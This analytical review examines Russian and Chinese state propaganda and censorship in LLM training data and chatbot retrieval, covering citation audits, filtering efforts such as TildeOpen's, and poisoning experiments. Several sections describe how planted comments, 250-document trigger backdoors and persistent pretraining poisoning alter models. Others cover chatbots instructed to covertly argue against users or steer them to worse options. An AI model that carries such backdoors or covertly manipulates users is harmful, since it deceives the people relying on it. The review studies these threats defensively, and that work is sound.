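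In StratCom's audit, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. This seems to contradict the data-void explanation, under which they would appear most often where other sources are scarce.

The studies conflict mostly because they counted different sources. The table above covers only the Pravda network, whose sites have few readers and little reputation, so a search engine should rank them highly only when nothing better exists. StratCom's citations were overwhelmingly to openly state-run media and state institutions. These have real audiences and many links from other sites, and they publish constantly about major events, so they can compete for the top results even on widely covered subjects.

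Language could explain the rest. A topic can be well documented in Latvian and English but have little independent coverage in Russian, since Russia's war laws deter much of that reporting. A Russian query would then run into something like a void, and part of the 34.6% would be an effect of passive censorship. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by counting the independent pages available on each topic in each language. If hostile-state citations remained common in Russian even where independent Russian pages were plentiful, the cause would be how sources are ranked rather than a shortage of independent ones.

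ISD's results by topic don't settle the dispute. Nearly a quarter of the answers about Ukraine's military recruitment cited Russian state-attributed sources, twice the rate for some other subjects. ISD suggests that data voids might be the reason. But Western newspapers have written a great deal about Ukraine's recruitment problems, and Russian media have written about them even more eagerly.

### Why these audits reveal little about training data

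A citation records a page that the system fetched while answering, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on that page or anything like it. Some of the cases above can hardly involve training. The Talarico video was far too recent to be in the training data, since it was less than two weeks old when the Council on Foreign Relations described the chatbots' mistakes. Miller makes the same distinction about the Demos audit and says this kind of manipulation works on the live web "without touching the model at all".

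The design of the questions can make retrieval even more prominent. Alyukov and colleagues ended every prompt by asking for a list of sources and their web addresses, which practically forces a chatbot to search.

The audits can't rule out influence through the training data either. A model can repeat a claim it learned in training without linking to anything, so a model that rarely cites Pravda may still have learned a lot from the network. Gemini's unsupported false answers might have come from its training, but it might also have invented them or drawn them from other pages it had found. Even when an answer includes a link, the claim may have come from somewhere else. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers.

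A simple improvement would be to ask each question twice, with web search on and off. If a false claim disappears when search is off, retrieval was probably the cause. If it remains, the model either learned it or made it up, and asking about an invented event of the same kind would help show which. For an open model, researchers could also use a memorisation probe. None of the five audits reports such a comparison, so they provide almost no evidence for or against the claim that LLM grooming has changed what models learn.

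### What slanted answers do to people

However often a chatbot gives slanted answers, they matter politically only if people believe them. Most research on this has asked volunteers to hold one conversation with a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a more realistic experiment, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

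| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the single conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a political argument. The effect may have been small because people resist covert persuasion, or just because the policy seldom came up. The reason hardly matters for estimating real-world influence, since people seldom discuss politics with chatbots in ordinary life either.

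State influence on today's chatbots is also much weaker than the treatment in this experiment. The experimenters fully controlled a chatbot that argued against its user whenever it could. Even among the Russian answers in StratCom's audit, almost two thirds cited no hostile-state source, and the answers were mostly accurate.

But the experiment measured opinions on a policy people already had views on, not whether they would believe that a Danish pilot had died. People have no prior opinion about an event they have never heard of, and they may have no other source to check the chatbot's answer against. A PNAS experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) suggests that covert slant can work much better in such conditions. Its 233 participants consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy.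 Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful. The participants had asked for advice and had little at stake, so the figures don't transfer to a war or an election, but they make it risky to apply the one-point result to unfamiliar facts.

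The people who see the most Russian sources may also be the hardest to persuade of anything new. In ISD's audit, questions that already assumed the Kremlin's version of events brought up the most Russian sources. A user who asks why NATO started the war has presumably made up his mind, so a slanted answer is more likely to strengthen his belief than to give him a new one.

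## Training experiments that add text and that leave text out

Researchers can separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching if they choose the training text themselves. Waight and colleagues did this with scripted news, but added it only at the end of training. In newer experiments, researchers train models from scratch and scatter the added text throughout the corpus. In other experiments, they leave text out, which is the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of censorship.

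### How much planted text reaches a corpus

Added text can only affect a model if it gets into the training corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments that outsiders post on websites would get in. They took copies of pages that Common Crawl had stored in late 2025, replaced the comments with their own, and ran the edited copies through the curation steps used for Olmo 3.

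They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The program that extracts a page's text kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed every filter. The chance that a crawled page ends up in the corpus with a planted comment is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Most of the loss happens in the filters. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often overall, at 7.2%, so the planted text had little effect on whether a page passed the filters.

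An estimated 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. This comparison overstates the influence of comments because it counts documents, not words. A planted comment averaged 37.5 words, so if 0.13% of documents each had one on a 750-word page, planted text would make up 0.0065% of the words. The 0.13% estimate also assumes that somebody posts on every page with comments, but in a separate count, only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Including only those pages lowers the estimate to 0.03%. However, most crawled pages never reach the corpus, so pages with planted comments would make up a larger share of the finished corpus.

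Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's pages and found no text advertisements, because scripts load the advertisements after a page opens and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. When the researchers used a crawler that does, some slots contained text, but none of the text they inspected came from an advertiser.

A state with its own websites doesn't need anyone's comment section, so the filters are its main obstacle.

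### A preference that post-training mostly removes

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of planted text by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included invented comparisons of two brands. The comparisons ranked Citroën above Renault for some models, and Boeing above Airbus or Pfizer above Moderna for others. They made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers then post-trained each model on example conversations that contained no planted text.

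They tested each model on 20 comparisons that it hadn't seen in training. For each one, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand or to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text favoured the promoted brand 51% to 57% of the time, which is close to no preference. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

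| Parameters | Before post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

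Before post-training, even the lowest rate of planted text clearly shifted the larger models. The effect at that rate grew with model size, but so did the amount of planted text, because the researchers trained larger models on more text. The largest model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens and the smallest on about 26,000.

Post-training removed most of the shift. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lower rates, the two largest kept 14% to 21%. The remaining shift in those two models is one to three points, which could easily be noise in a test with only three pairs of brands.

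The table covers text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Most propaganda is ordinary prose, which the researchers tested at the highest rate. Before post-training, prose shifted the models about as much as the conversations did, but after post-training the shift was close to zero in the two largest models (0.1 and −0.3 points). This is probably because a post-trained model answers in the form of a conversation, so text in that form influences its answers more.

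This result is fairly reassuring about propaganda in news articles, and Waight and colleagues likewise found that post-training could weaken the effect of scripted news. But the Citroën experiment used models that are tiny by current standards, and it tested preference for a car brand rather than views of a government. The test also measures which of two given answers a model assigns a higher probability, and that can shift without any change in what the model writes.

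An earlier study of planted beliefs is less reassuring. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted conversations. Some conversations favoured one product over another, and others stated falsehoods, such as that California is larger than Texas. The models still leaned towards the planted answers after post-training on example answers and on comparisons between answers.

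Zhang and colleagues planted only conversations, the form that lasted best at the largest size in the later study. They tried rates below 0.1% only for a different attack, in which a secret phrase makes the model produce gibberish. Their finding that 0.001% can be enough therefore doesn't apply to beliefs.

In a corpus like Olmo 3's, with 5.9 trillion tokens in the main training round, 0.1% is 5.9 billion tokens. The roughly 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl would come to about 40 million tokens, or 0.0007% of the corpus, if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. They also cover a wide range of subjects instead of repeating one comparison.

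### What 250 documents can do

People who worry about propaganda in training data often cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model. A backdoor is a hidden reaction to a particular phrase, called the trigger. In the main experiment, the model produced random text when the prompt contained the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

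The researchers trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on corpora containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' corpus. For this kind of backdoor, then, an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed share of the corpus. Researchers had mostly assumed the opposite, which would make large models much harder to attack.

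The backdoor doesn't affect what the model tells people about a war, because an ordinary user would never type the trigger that activates it. DFRLab and others still bring up the number 250 in debates about propaganda, probably because the Pravda network publishes that many articles about every 20 minutes.

Models also learn triggers unusually easily. No clean document contains the trigger, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model to react to it differently, and adding more clean text probably doesn't weaken the effect much. But a model learns about a well-known war from everything people have written about it, so the effect of a single claim about the war should depend on the claim's share of the text.

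*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers trained existing models further on passages about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how many of the passages were false.

| False passages | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | Over 55% |

The share and the number of false passages rose together in this experiment, so it can't strictly show which of the two matters. The extra training also used only this set of passages, not a whole web corpus. Still, the pattern looks very different from a backdoor that works fully once a small number of documents is in the training data.

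The brand experiment allows a more direct comparison. At the lowest rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 backdoor documents. Its preference for the promoted brand rose from 52.5% to 63.7%, and only about 2 points of that rise remained after post-training. Roughly the same amount of text that reliably planted a backdoor therefore changed the brand preference only modestly. Graf and colleagues nevertheless use 250 documents as their benchmark when they discuss how feasible an attack through comments would be.

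The number may be more relevant to data voids. If the only pages about a rumour are the ones that spread it, there is as little competing text about the rumour as there is about a trigger. A few hundred documents might then be enough to teach a model the rumour, though this experiment didn't test that.

Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. Their study therefore doesn't support DFRLab's view that only a full retrain helps, though they didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, said in its announcement that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

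Propaganda can be harder to remove from training text than backdoors. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, while claims that one brand is better survived in 65.3%. A claim written in normal language looks like any other text, so rewriting that removes gibberish may still leave most of the propaganda.

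### Leaving a subject out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on missing text, though its aim was to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon, not to study censorship. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the hazardous text. Their strictest filter dropped documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main round of training and 9.4% in a shorter final round.

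The filtered models lacked specialist knowledge about subjects such as dangerous viruses and how to modify them. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions than on a harder format that doesn't let a model compare the possible answers, where they scored no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge or common sense, so standard tests would not have revealed the gap.

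The researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the models still performed much worse than the unfiltered one. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

Another comparison helps distinguish missing text from trained refusal. The researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. Models with suppressed knowledge quickly regained it, but the filtered models did not. The same test could be run on a Chinese model with published parameters. If the model began answering questions about the Tiananmen protests after further training on cookery or football, the information must already have been in it. If it still didn't answer, that would be weaker evidence of missing text, because the refusals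 might have survived the extra training.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the filtered corpus, expecting it to make the models even more ignorant. It didn't, and the false documents often improved the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, and that many unconnected errors don't produce a coherent false belief. In this study, removing text kept the models ignorant much more reliably than adding falsehoods did. But a state's version of events is usually more consistent than randomly altered biology, so it is probably easier for a model to learn.

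In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed medical text and found that filtering became more effective as they used more computing power for training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) found that withheld skills took less data to regain as models progressed. These findings are compatible, because the gap left by missing text can widen even as it takes less data to close. Marosi and Antal also found that a chess model could choose legal responses to check almost as well without explicit training on them. A model can infer such responses from the rest of the game, but general progress doesn't let it infer the name of a protester whom nobody was allowed to write about.

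### How far biology resembles politics

O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole subject, but censors normally remove only one side. If censors delete every critical article about the collapsed bridge, the ministry's statement remains, and a model trained on the remaining text will be confident and one-sided rather than ignorant. The biology experiment is therefore a better analogy for a banned event that official media never mention than for a subject like Taiwan, which they write about constantly.

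O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They point out that filtering out toxic text has not reliably stopped models from being toxic. If they are right about this difference, censorship should be good at hiding the date of a massacre and much worse at making a model approve of the government. A one-sided corpus might still produce that approval, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

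A censor also has less control than the researchers, who could filter the entire corpus. Even a few documents from exiles or foreigners could spoil the effect of censoring a well-known event, though a censor's control over text about a local event may be nearly as complete as the researchers'.

### What post-training and retrieval can repair

The available evidence suggests that missing text has a more durable effect than added text. Post-training removed most of the planted brand preference in the larger models, even though the examples weren't chosen for that purpose. It can't restore a missing fact unless the examples include it. This comparison is partly an inference, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't put their models through ordinary post-training. However, they did train them on 305 million tokens of directly relevant text, which is a much harsher test than most post-training would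 be.

Retrieval can make up for text left out of training. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave the filtered models the relevant summary with each question. The models answered well, which showed that they lacked the knowledge but could use it when it was supplied. This is a weakness in the researchers' filtering method, but it is encouraging for anyone worried about censorship. A chatbot whose training text left out the bridge collapse can still describe it correctly if it finds the newspaper's article.

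This only works if the article is still online and the chatbot searches for it. The chatbot will probably search if a user asks why the bridge collapsed, but if the user asks for a short history of the town, it may answer from what it learned in training and leave out the collapse, with nothing to alert the user or trigger a search.

Retrieval is a less dependable remedy for added text, because a state can flood the search results too. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that repeating a claim in the retrieved text sways models' answers, though less when the models already have documents from both sides. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), researchers gave models conflicting details about invented people, for instance from a government registry and from a social media source that was repeated. Telling Google's Gemma models to consider source credibility and repetition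 reduced the effect of repetition but didn't eliminate it. So a search that returns ten copies of an official story and one independent report may not correct a slant from training, and could make it worse.

Warning labels in the training text don't seem to be a dependable fix either. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents clearly marked as false, and the models still absorbed all but the most outlandish claims. An article that quotes a false rumour to debunk it could therefore help teach models the rumour, though most debunkings also explain what is true.

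### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody seems to have trained matched models from scratch with and without one side's political text. Experiments that added brand preferences or left out biology are useful substitutes, but they used different models, subjects and tests, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared. It is still unclear how much of the gap between a chatbot's Chinese and English answers comes from official text and how much comes from missing criticism.

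A direct test would be to train four models on different versions of a Chinese web corpus: the full corpus, one without the official text, one without the critical text, and one without either. The researchers would replace whatever they removed with neutral text of the same length, give all four models the same post-training, and ask them the same questions with search switched off. Training each model several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

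The experiment should no longer be too expensive to run. Graf and colleagues trained each of their 1.3-billion-parameter models in about nine hours on four servers, and O'Brien and colleagues trained several models five times that size. Finding the text would be harder. Researchers can match scripted news against the originals, but criticism has no standard wording, and censorship would already have kept much of it out of the corpus. Removing what remains would show what further censorship could do. To measure the effect of past censorship, researchers would need a fifth model, trained on the full corpus plus archived copies of deleted posts.

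## Filters against propaganda: TildeOpen, exclusion lists and classifiers

The obvious defence against flooding is to filter state propaganda out of the training text. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did this for TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. Few developers describe such filtering and their reasons for it, but Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) do so in *TildeOpen LLM*.

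### Two filters, one for websites and one for subjects

Tilde combined existing corpora rather than crawling the web itself. Its sources included FineWeb-2 and CulturaX, the corpus in which Waight and colleagues searched for Chinese official text. Tilde's first filter, applied to every language, removed whole websites. The developers looked at the 300 most frequent domains in each language and applied public blacklists as well as their own. The blocked domains include outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network.

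The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda. This is unsurprising, given that only 12% of the Chinese pages with official text came from known government and news domains. So the developers added a second filter, for Russian only. They sorted the documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics from words that tend to occur together, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people.

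This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. If those were of average length, they contained roughly 4 billion tokens, about two fifths as many as all of Tilde's Latvian text.

The method sorts texts by vocabulary, so it can't distinguish between texts that use similar words to make opposing claims. Suppose the Russian defence ministry denies that Russian forces bombed a hospital, and Meduza, a Russian-language news site in exile in Latvia, reports that they did. Both texts are about war, so both would probably end up in a deleted cluster. The method could also delete a harmless article about Peter the Great.

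Bergmanis and colleagues give two reasons for treating Russian differently. The first is the volume of Russian propaganda, for which they cite the Pravda network's supposed 3.6 million articles in 2024 and NewsGuard's 33%. They present both figures as more reliable than they are. The second, much stronger reason is that Russian law punishes people who contradict the state about the war or LGBT rights, so Russian text on these subjects is one-sided even where no propagandist wrote it.

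That argument concerns passive censorship, and deleting the state's side doesn't bring back the side the law suppressed. The model has to rely on what it learned from text in other languages, where Bergmanis and colleagues expect a wider range of views. That knowledge may not carry over fully, since Chinese scripted news changed Llama 2's English answers less than its Chinese ones.

Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that the heavy filtering may have kept the model from learning some social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. They didn't measure that loss, or whether the filters changed any of the model's answers. Their tests covered grammar, reading comprehension, exam questions and translation. Isolating the filters' effect would have required training a second model without them, and training the first took about 1.5 million GPU hours. They also didn't test for political bias,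 and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

TildeOpen's developers explain that bias benchmarks don't exist for languages like Latvian and Estonian, and that translated American ones don't work well. That is a good reason not to use American tests of racial stereotypes, but it doesn't justify skipping tests altogether. The developers could have compared the model's answers in different languages, as Waight and colleagues did, which needs no benchmark. They could also have tried the topic filter on a much smaller model.

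### Legal duty or editorial choice?

Bergmanis and colleagues call compliance with the restrictions on Russian outlets "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". That description is at best partly true of the domain filter.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/350 forbids operators to broadcast the content of listed outlets, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to broadcast" it. Guidance from the European Commission (2023) applies this to anyone who does so commercially or professionally. The European Commission (2026) still called the ban broad and comprehensive in July, after a court judgment on what "operator" means. The ban is broad in who must obey it and what kinds of help it covers, but the act it forbids is still broadcasting. A company that stores an RT article in a training corpus hasn't shown it to an audience.

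The case for a legal duty is stronger if the model later recites the article, as Llama 3.1 405B did with RT's story about biolabs. A cautious European developer therefore has a reason to leave RT out, although the regulation doesn't clearly require it. Chatbots that fetch and summarise such articles come much closer to broadcasting than a training corpus does. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) names the three that did this for Reporters Without Borders. This shows that companies don't all read the law the way Tilde does, but it doesn't settle what the law requires, because the developers of these chatbots may be breaking it.

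The claim fits other parts of the blacklist even less well. Tilde wrote some of the list itself. For the Pravda network, the EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, which is different from imposing a broadcasting ban on the websites. Bergmanis and colleagues also say that the decisions of Latvia's regulator are binding across the EU, which seems doubtful because the Commission's guidance links to separate lists from Lithuania, Austria, Estonia and Denmark.

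No sanction requires the topic filter. Bergmanis and colleagues mention the legal duty only when discussing domains, and they defend the topic filter on other grounds. The filter is an editorial choice, although they don't call it one. Somebody at Tilde decided that Russian texts about history, but not those about cooking, were too likely to mislead the model.

Tilde's choice may well be a good one, but a censor could use the same method. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, explains that keyword and domain filters can easily remove particular facts or events, while trained classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. China's standard for training data also relies on keywords and classifiers. The main difference is that Tilde chose its filter freely and disclosed it publicly. *Position* also warns that filtering public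 data can influence models whose developers don't know about the filtering. Tilde's description lets anyone who builds on TildeOpen see what is missing.

### What an exclusion list does to answers

Developers can also block sites during retrieval. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested this in 2026. GDI compiles lists of disinformation sites for advertisers, so it has some stake in the result.

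It first asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about data voids that Kremlin-aligned sites had filled. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers repeating the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of these, answers presenting it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of these, answers flagging or contradicting it | 60% | 20% |
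| Share of all 128 answers presenting it as true | 20% | 34% |

Claude handled the claims much better than the other models, although the headline figure of about 70% makes them look equally bad. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI it hadn't, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. This answer repeats the claim, but it is hard to think of a more useful one.

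Mistral's eight answers to the same question fell into four categories, ranging from a claim that there was no evidence Russia held the village to a plain statement that it did. GDI would therefore have learned very little about Mistral from a single query.

GDI then gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 answers with matched answers produced without the list. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34).

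GDI acknowledges that these numbers are too small to show a difference. If the answers were independent of each other, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven, so the list could have helped or harmed noticeably without the test detecting it.

Blocked claims will probably still get past an exclusion list because other websites repost articles from state media, as ISD's audit showed. Blocking could even remove a useful warning sign. Claude treated the Volnoye story as suspect because all its sources were Russian state media. If the list had hidden those sources and left one obscure site that copied the story, Claude might have treated the story as more reliable.

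### How many innocent pages a classifier removes

Ordinary newspapers also publish arguments that the Kremlin likes, and no list of propaganda sites will catch those. To measure how much this matters, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, took twenty recurring claims from Russian state media, such as that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt the EU, and searched for them in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 388 of them (18%) supported the claim. That share is probably higher than most people would encounter, because about half of the pages came from searches worded the way a propagandist would put it.

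The researchers merged four public lists of propaganda sites into one blocklist and compared it with the coders' decisions. The blocklist caught 35% of the supporting pages overall, ranging from 69% in Russian to 4% in German. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news sites, government sites and similar sources. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and boomerang on Europe.

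A classifier that reads each page can do better. Researchers usually score such classifiers with a number called F1, which combines two others. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged pages that really support the claim, and recall (*R*) is the share of supporting pages that the classifier flags. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is 1 for a perfect filter and low if either number is low. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a filter that removed nothing at all would be right about 82% of the pages.

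The best single result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reading the pages in their original languages, with a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.70 and therefore an F1 of 0.73. If 180 of 1,000 pages supported a claim, GPT-5.4 would correctly flag 70% of the 180, or 126 pages. Those would be 76% of all the pages it flagged, so it would flag about 166 in total, including about 40 that do not support a claim. The table gives the same calculation for other filters, including SetFit, a small classifier that the researchers trained on the coders' labels.

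| Filter | Supporting pages removed (of 180) | Supporting pages left | Innocent pages removed (of 820) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 63 | 117 | 84 | 0.39 |
| SetFit | 79 | 101 | 41 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 142 | 38 | 131 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 126 | 54 | 40 | 0.73 |

The blocklist removes 84 pages that don't support the particular claim, but they come from propaganda sites, and many developers would be glad to exclude them anyway.

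The classifiers' mistakes are more worrying. In a corpus of 10 million pages on these subjects, a filter with GPT-5.4's error rates would leave in 540,000 pages that support propaganda claims and delete about 400,000 that don't. Tonneau and colleagues found that the models tend to treat a page as supporting a claim just because it discusses the claim. Many of the wrongly deleted pages would therefore be neutral reports on disputed subjects, and some might be debunkings, which a one-sided corpus especially needs.

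Developers also can't easily afford to run a frontier model over billions of pages. A small open model like Qwen2.5-7B costs far less, but in this example it removes nearly as many innocent pages as pages that support propaganda.

Newer models will probably score higher, but the labels limit how much the scores can mean, because the coders agreed only moderately (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They rarely disagreed about whether a page called the Ukrainian army weak because of its gay soldiers, but for about a quarter of the pages they disagreed about whether the page described Russia's economy as stable despite sanctions.

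Some of the twenty claims are also respectable opinions. Many people with no sympathy for Putin believe that Europe's foreign policy has double standards. Tonneau and colleagues stress that their labels describe a page's content, not its author or publisher, but they suggest that reliable detection would help developers filter training data. A developer who filtered by these labels would delete the *taz* commentary, which expresses a view that many German voters hold.

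### A filtered Ukrainian model that did badly in Russian

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested whether models made for a particular country resist propaganda against it. They compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three versions that other teams had trained further: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. They asked each model about ten Kremlin claims, such as that the 2014 revolution in Kyiv was an American-organised coup, and had it divide 100% between the factual position and the Kremlin's. These are the averages for detailed, analytical questions in Russian.

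| Model | Made for | Weight on the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | General use | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

Lapa favoured the Kremlin's position on six of the ten claims. It scored below the four-model average in every language, by 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian.

This is surprising because Lapa's developers had filtered for propaganda. The Ukrainian team was working on a similar approach at about the same time as Tilde, which Bergmanis and colleagues believed was the first to do so. In the dev.ua interview *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*, project leader Yuriy Paniv explains that the team built a classifier to estimate how true a text is, ran it on the text they were adding, and removed whatever it flagged as propaganda. They also trained Lapa on questions about false narratives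 with fact-based answers, starting from material by the fact-checkers at VoxCheck. In its announcement, Lapa LLM reports that the approach was effective in the team's own tests.

The filter could only have had a limited effect, because it couldn't remove whatever Gemma had already learned from Russian propaganda. By Paniv's account, Google had trained Gemma on 6 trillion tokens. Lapa's developers added about 35 billion, so they filtered about 0.6% of the total.

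That doesn't explain why Lapa did worse than Gemma. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that the added text contained little political argument, and that Lapa, with little training in Russian, relies on what Gemma learned. But then Lapa should score near Gemma's 70%, not 50.5%. Something in the further training seems to have made Lapa worse. Its developers replaced 80,000 of the 250,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary with Ukrainian ones, which could have damaged its Russian.

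The percentages aren't very reliable, however. The test covered only ten claims, and asking each question five times added no information because the scores were identical every time. One of Gemma's answers described the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation as much stronger but gave that position only 35%. Still, Lapa's written answers are consistent with its scores. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa's answer presented the Kremlin's arguments as legitimate history, while Saiga's described them as propaganda.

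So a model made for Ukrainians can't be relied on to resist Russian claims in Russian. The study doesn't show that filtering was useless or harmful, because nobody trained a version of Lapa without filtering.

The exceptions are more encouraging. All four models put 75% on the factual position when asked in Russian about the annexation of Crimea, and Lapa never fell below 60% on the killings in Bucha. Kamińska and Klynina think the legal and forensic documentation on these subjects is so dense that further training couldn't override it, and they propose adding dense documentation from many sources on other subjects too. The proposal is sensible, but they didn't count any documents to test this explanation. Two of the models also gave word-for-word identical answers about Crimea, perhaps only because further training had left Gemma's answer unchanged.

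### Putting text back

A filter can lower the state's share of a corpus, but it can't add accounts that the corpus never contained. Those accounts also have to be in the language people use with the model. Since Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources mainly in answers in Russian, more good text in Latvian would do little for Latvia's Russian speakers.

If a censor deleted a text after a crawler had copied it, developers may be able to recover it from an old crawl or from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Tonneau and colleagues did something similar when 599 of their pages wouldn't load properly, recovering 261 by downloading them again and using the Wayback Machine. Many of the missing pages were from Russian state outlets, so archives preserve propaganda as well as criticism. Recovering deleted text also raises an ethical problem, because someone in Moscow who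 deleted an anti-war post to stay out of prison may not want a chatbot to repeat it.

Exile media are the most obvious source of new text, at least on national subjects. Tilde could have improved its topic filter with little effort by exempting a list of independent Russian outlets. The filter would then have kept Meduza's report on the hospital and removed the ministry's denial. Removing one side of a subject instead of the whole subject would have made the filter even more of an editorial choice.

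Developers could also translate independent reporting from other languages. Machine translation seems good enough for this. Native or fluent speakers checked 78 of the pages that a small OpenAI model had translated into English for SWARM, and rated 86% of the translations fully adequate and none seriously wrong. TildeOpen's training data already includes 71 billion tokens of parallel text (the same passages in two languages), almost as much as its 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, but Tilde selected it for translation quality, not subject matter. Translated news also keeps its writers' outlook, so a model trained on a Latvian newspaper in Russian translation would learn what Latvians think about the war, not what a Russian opponent of it would have written.

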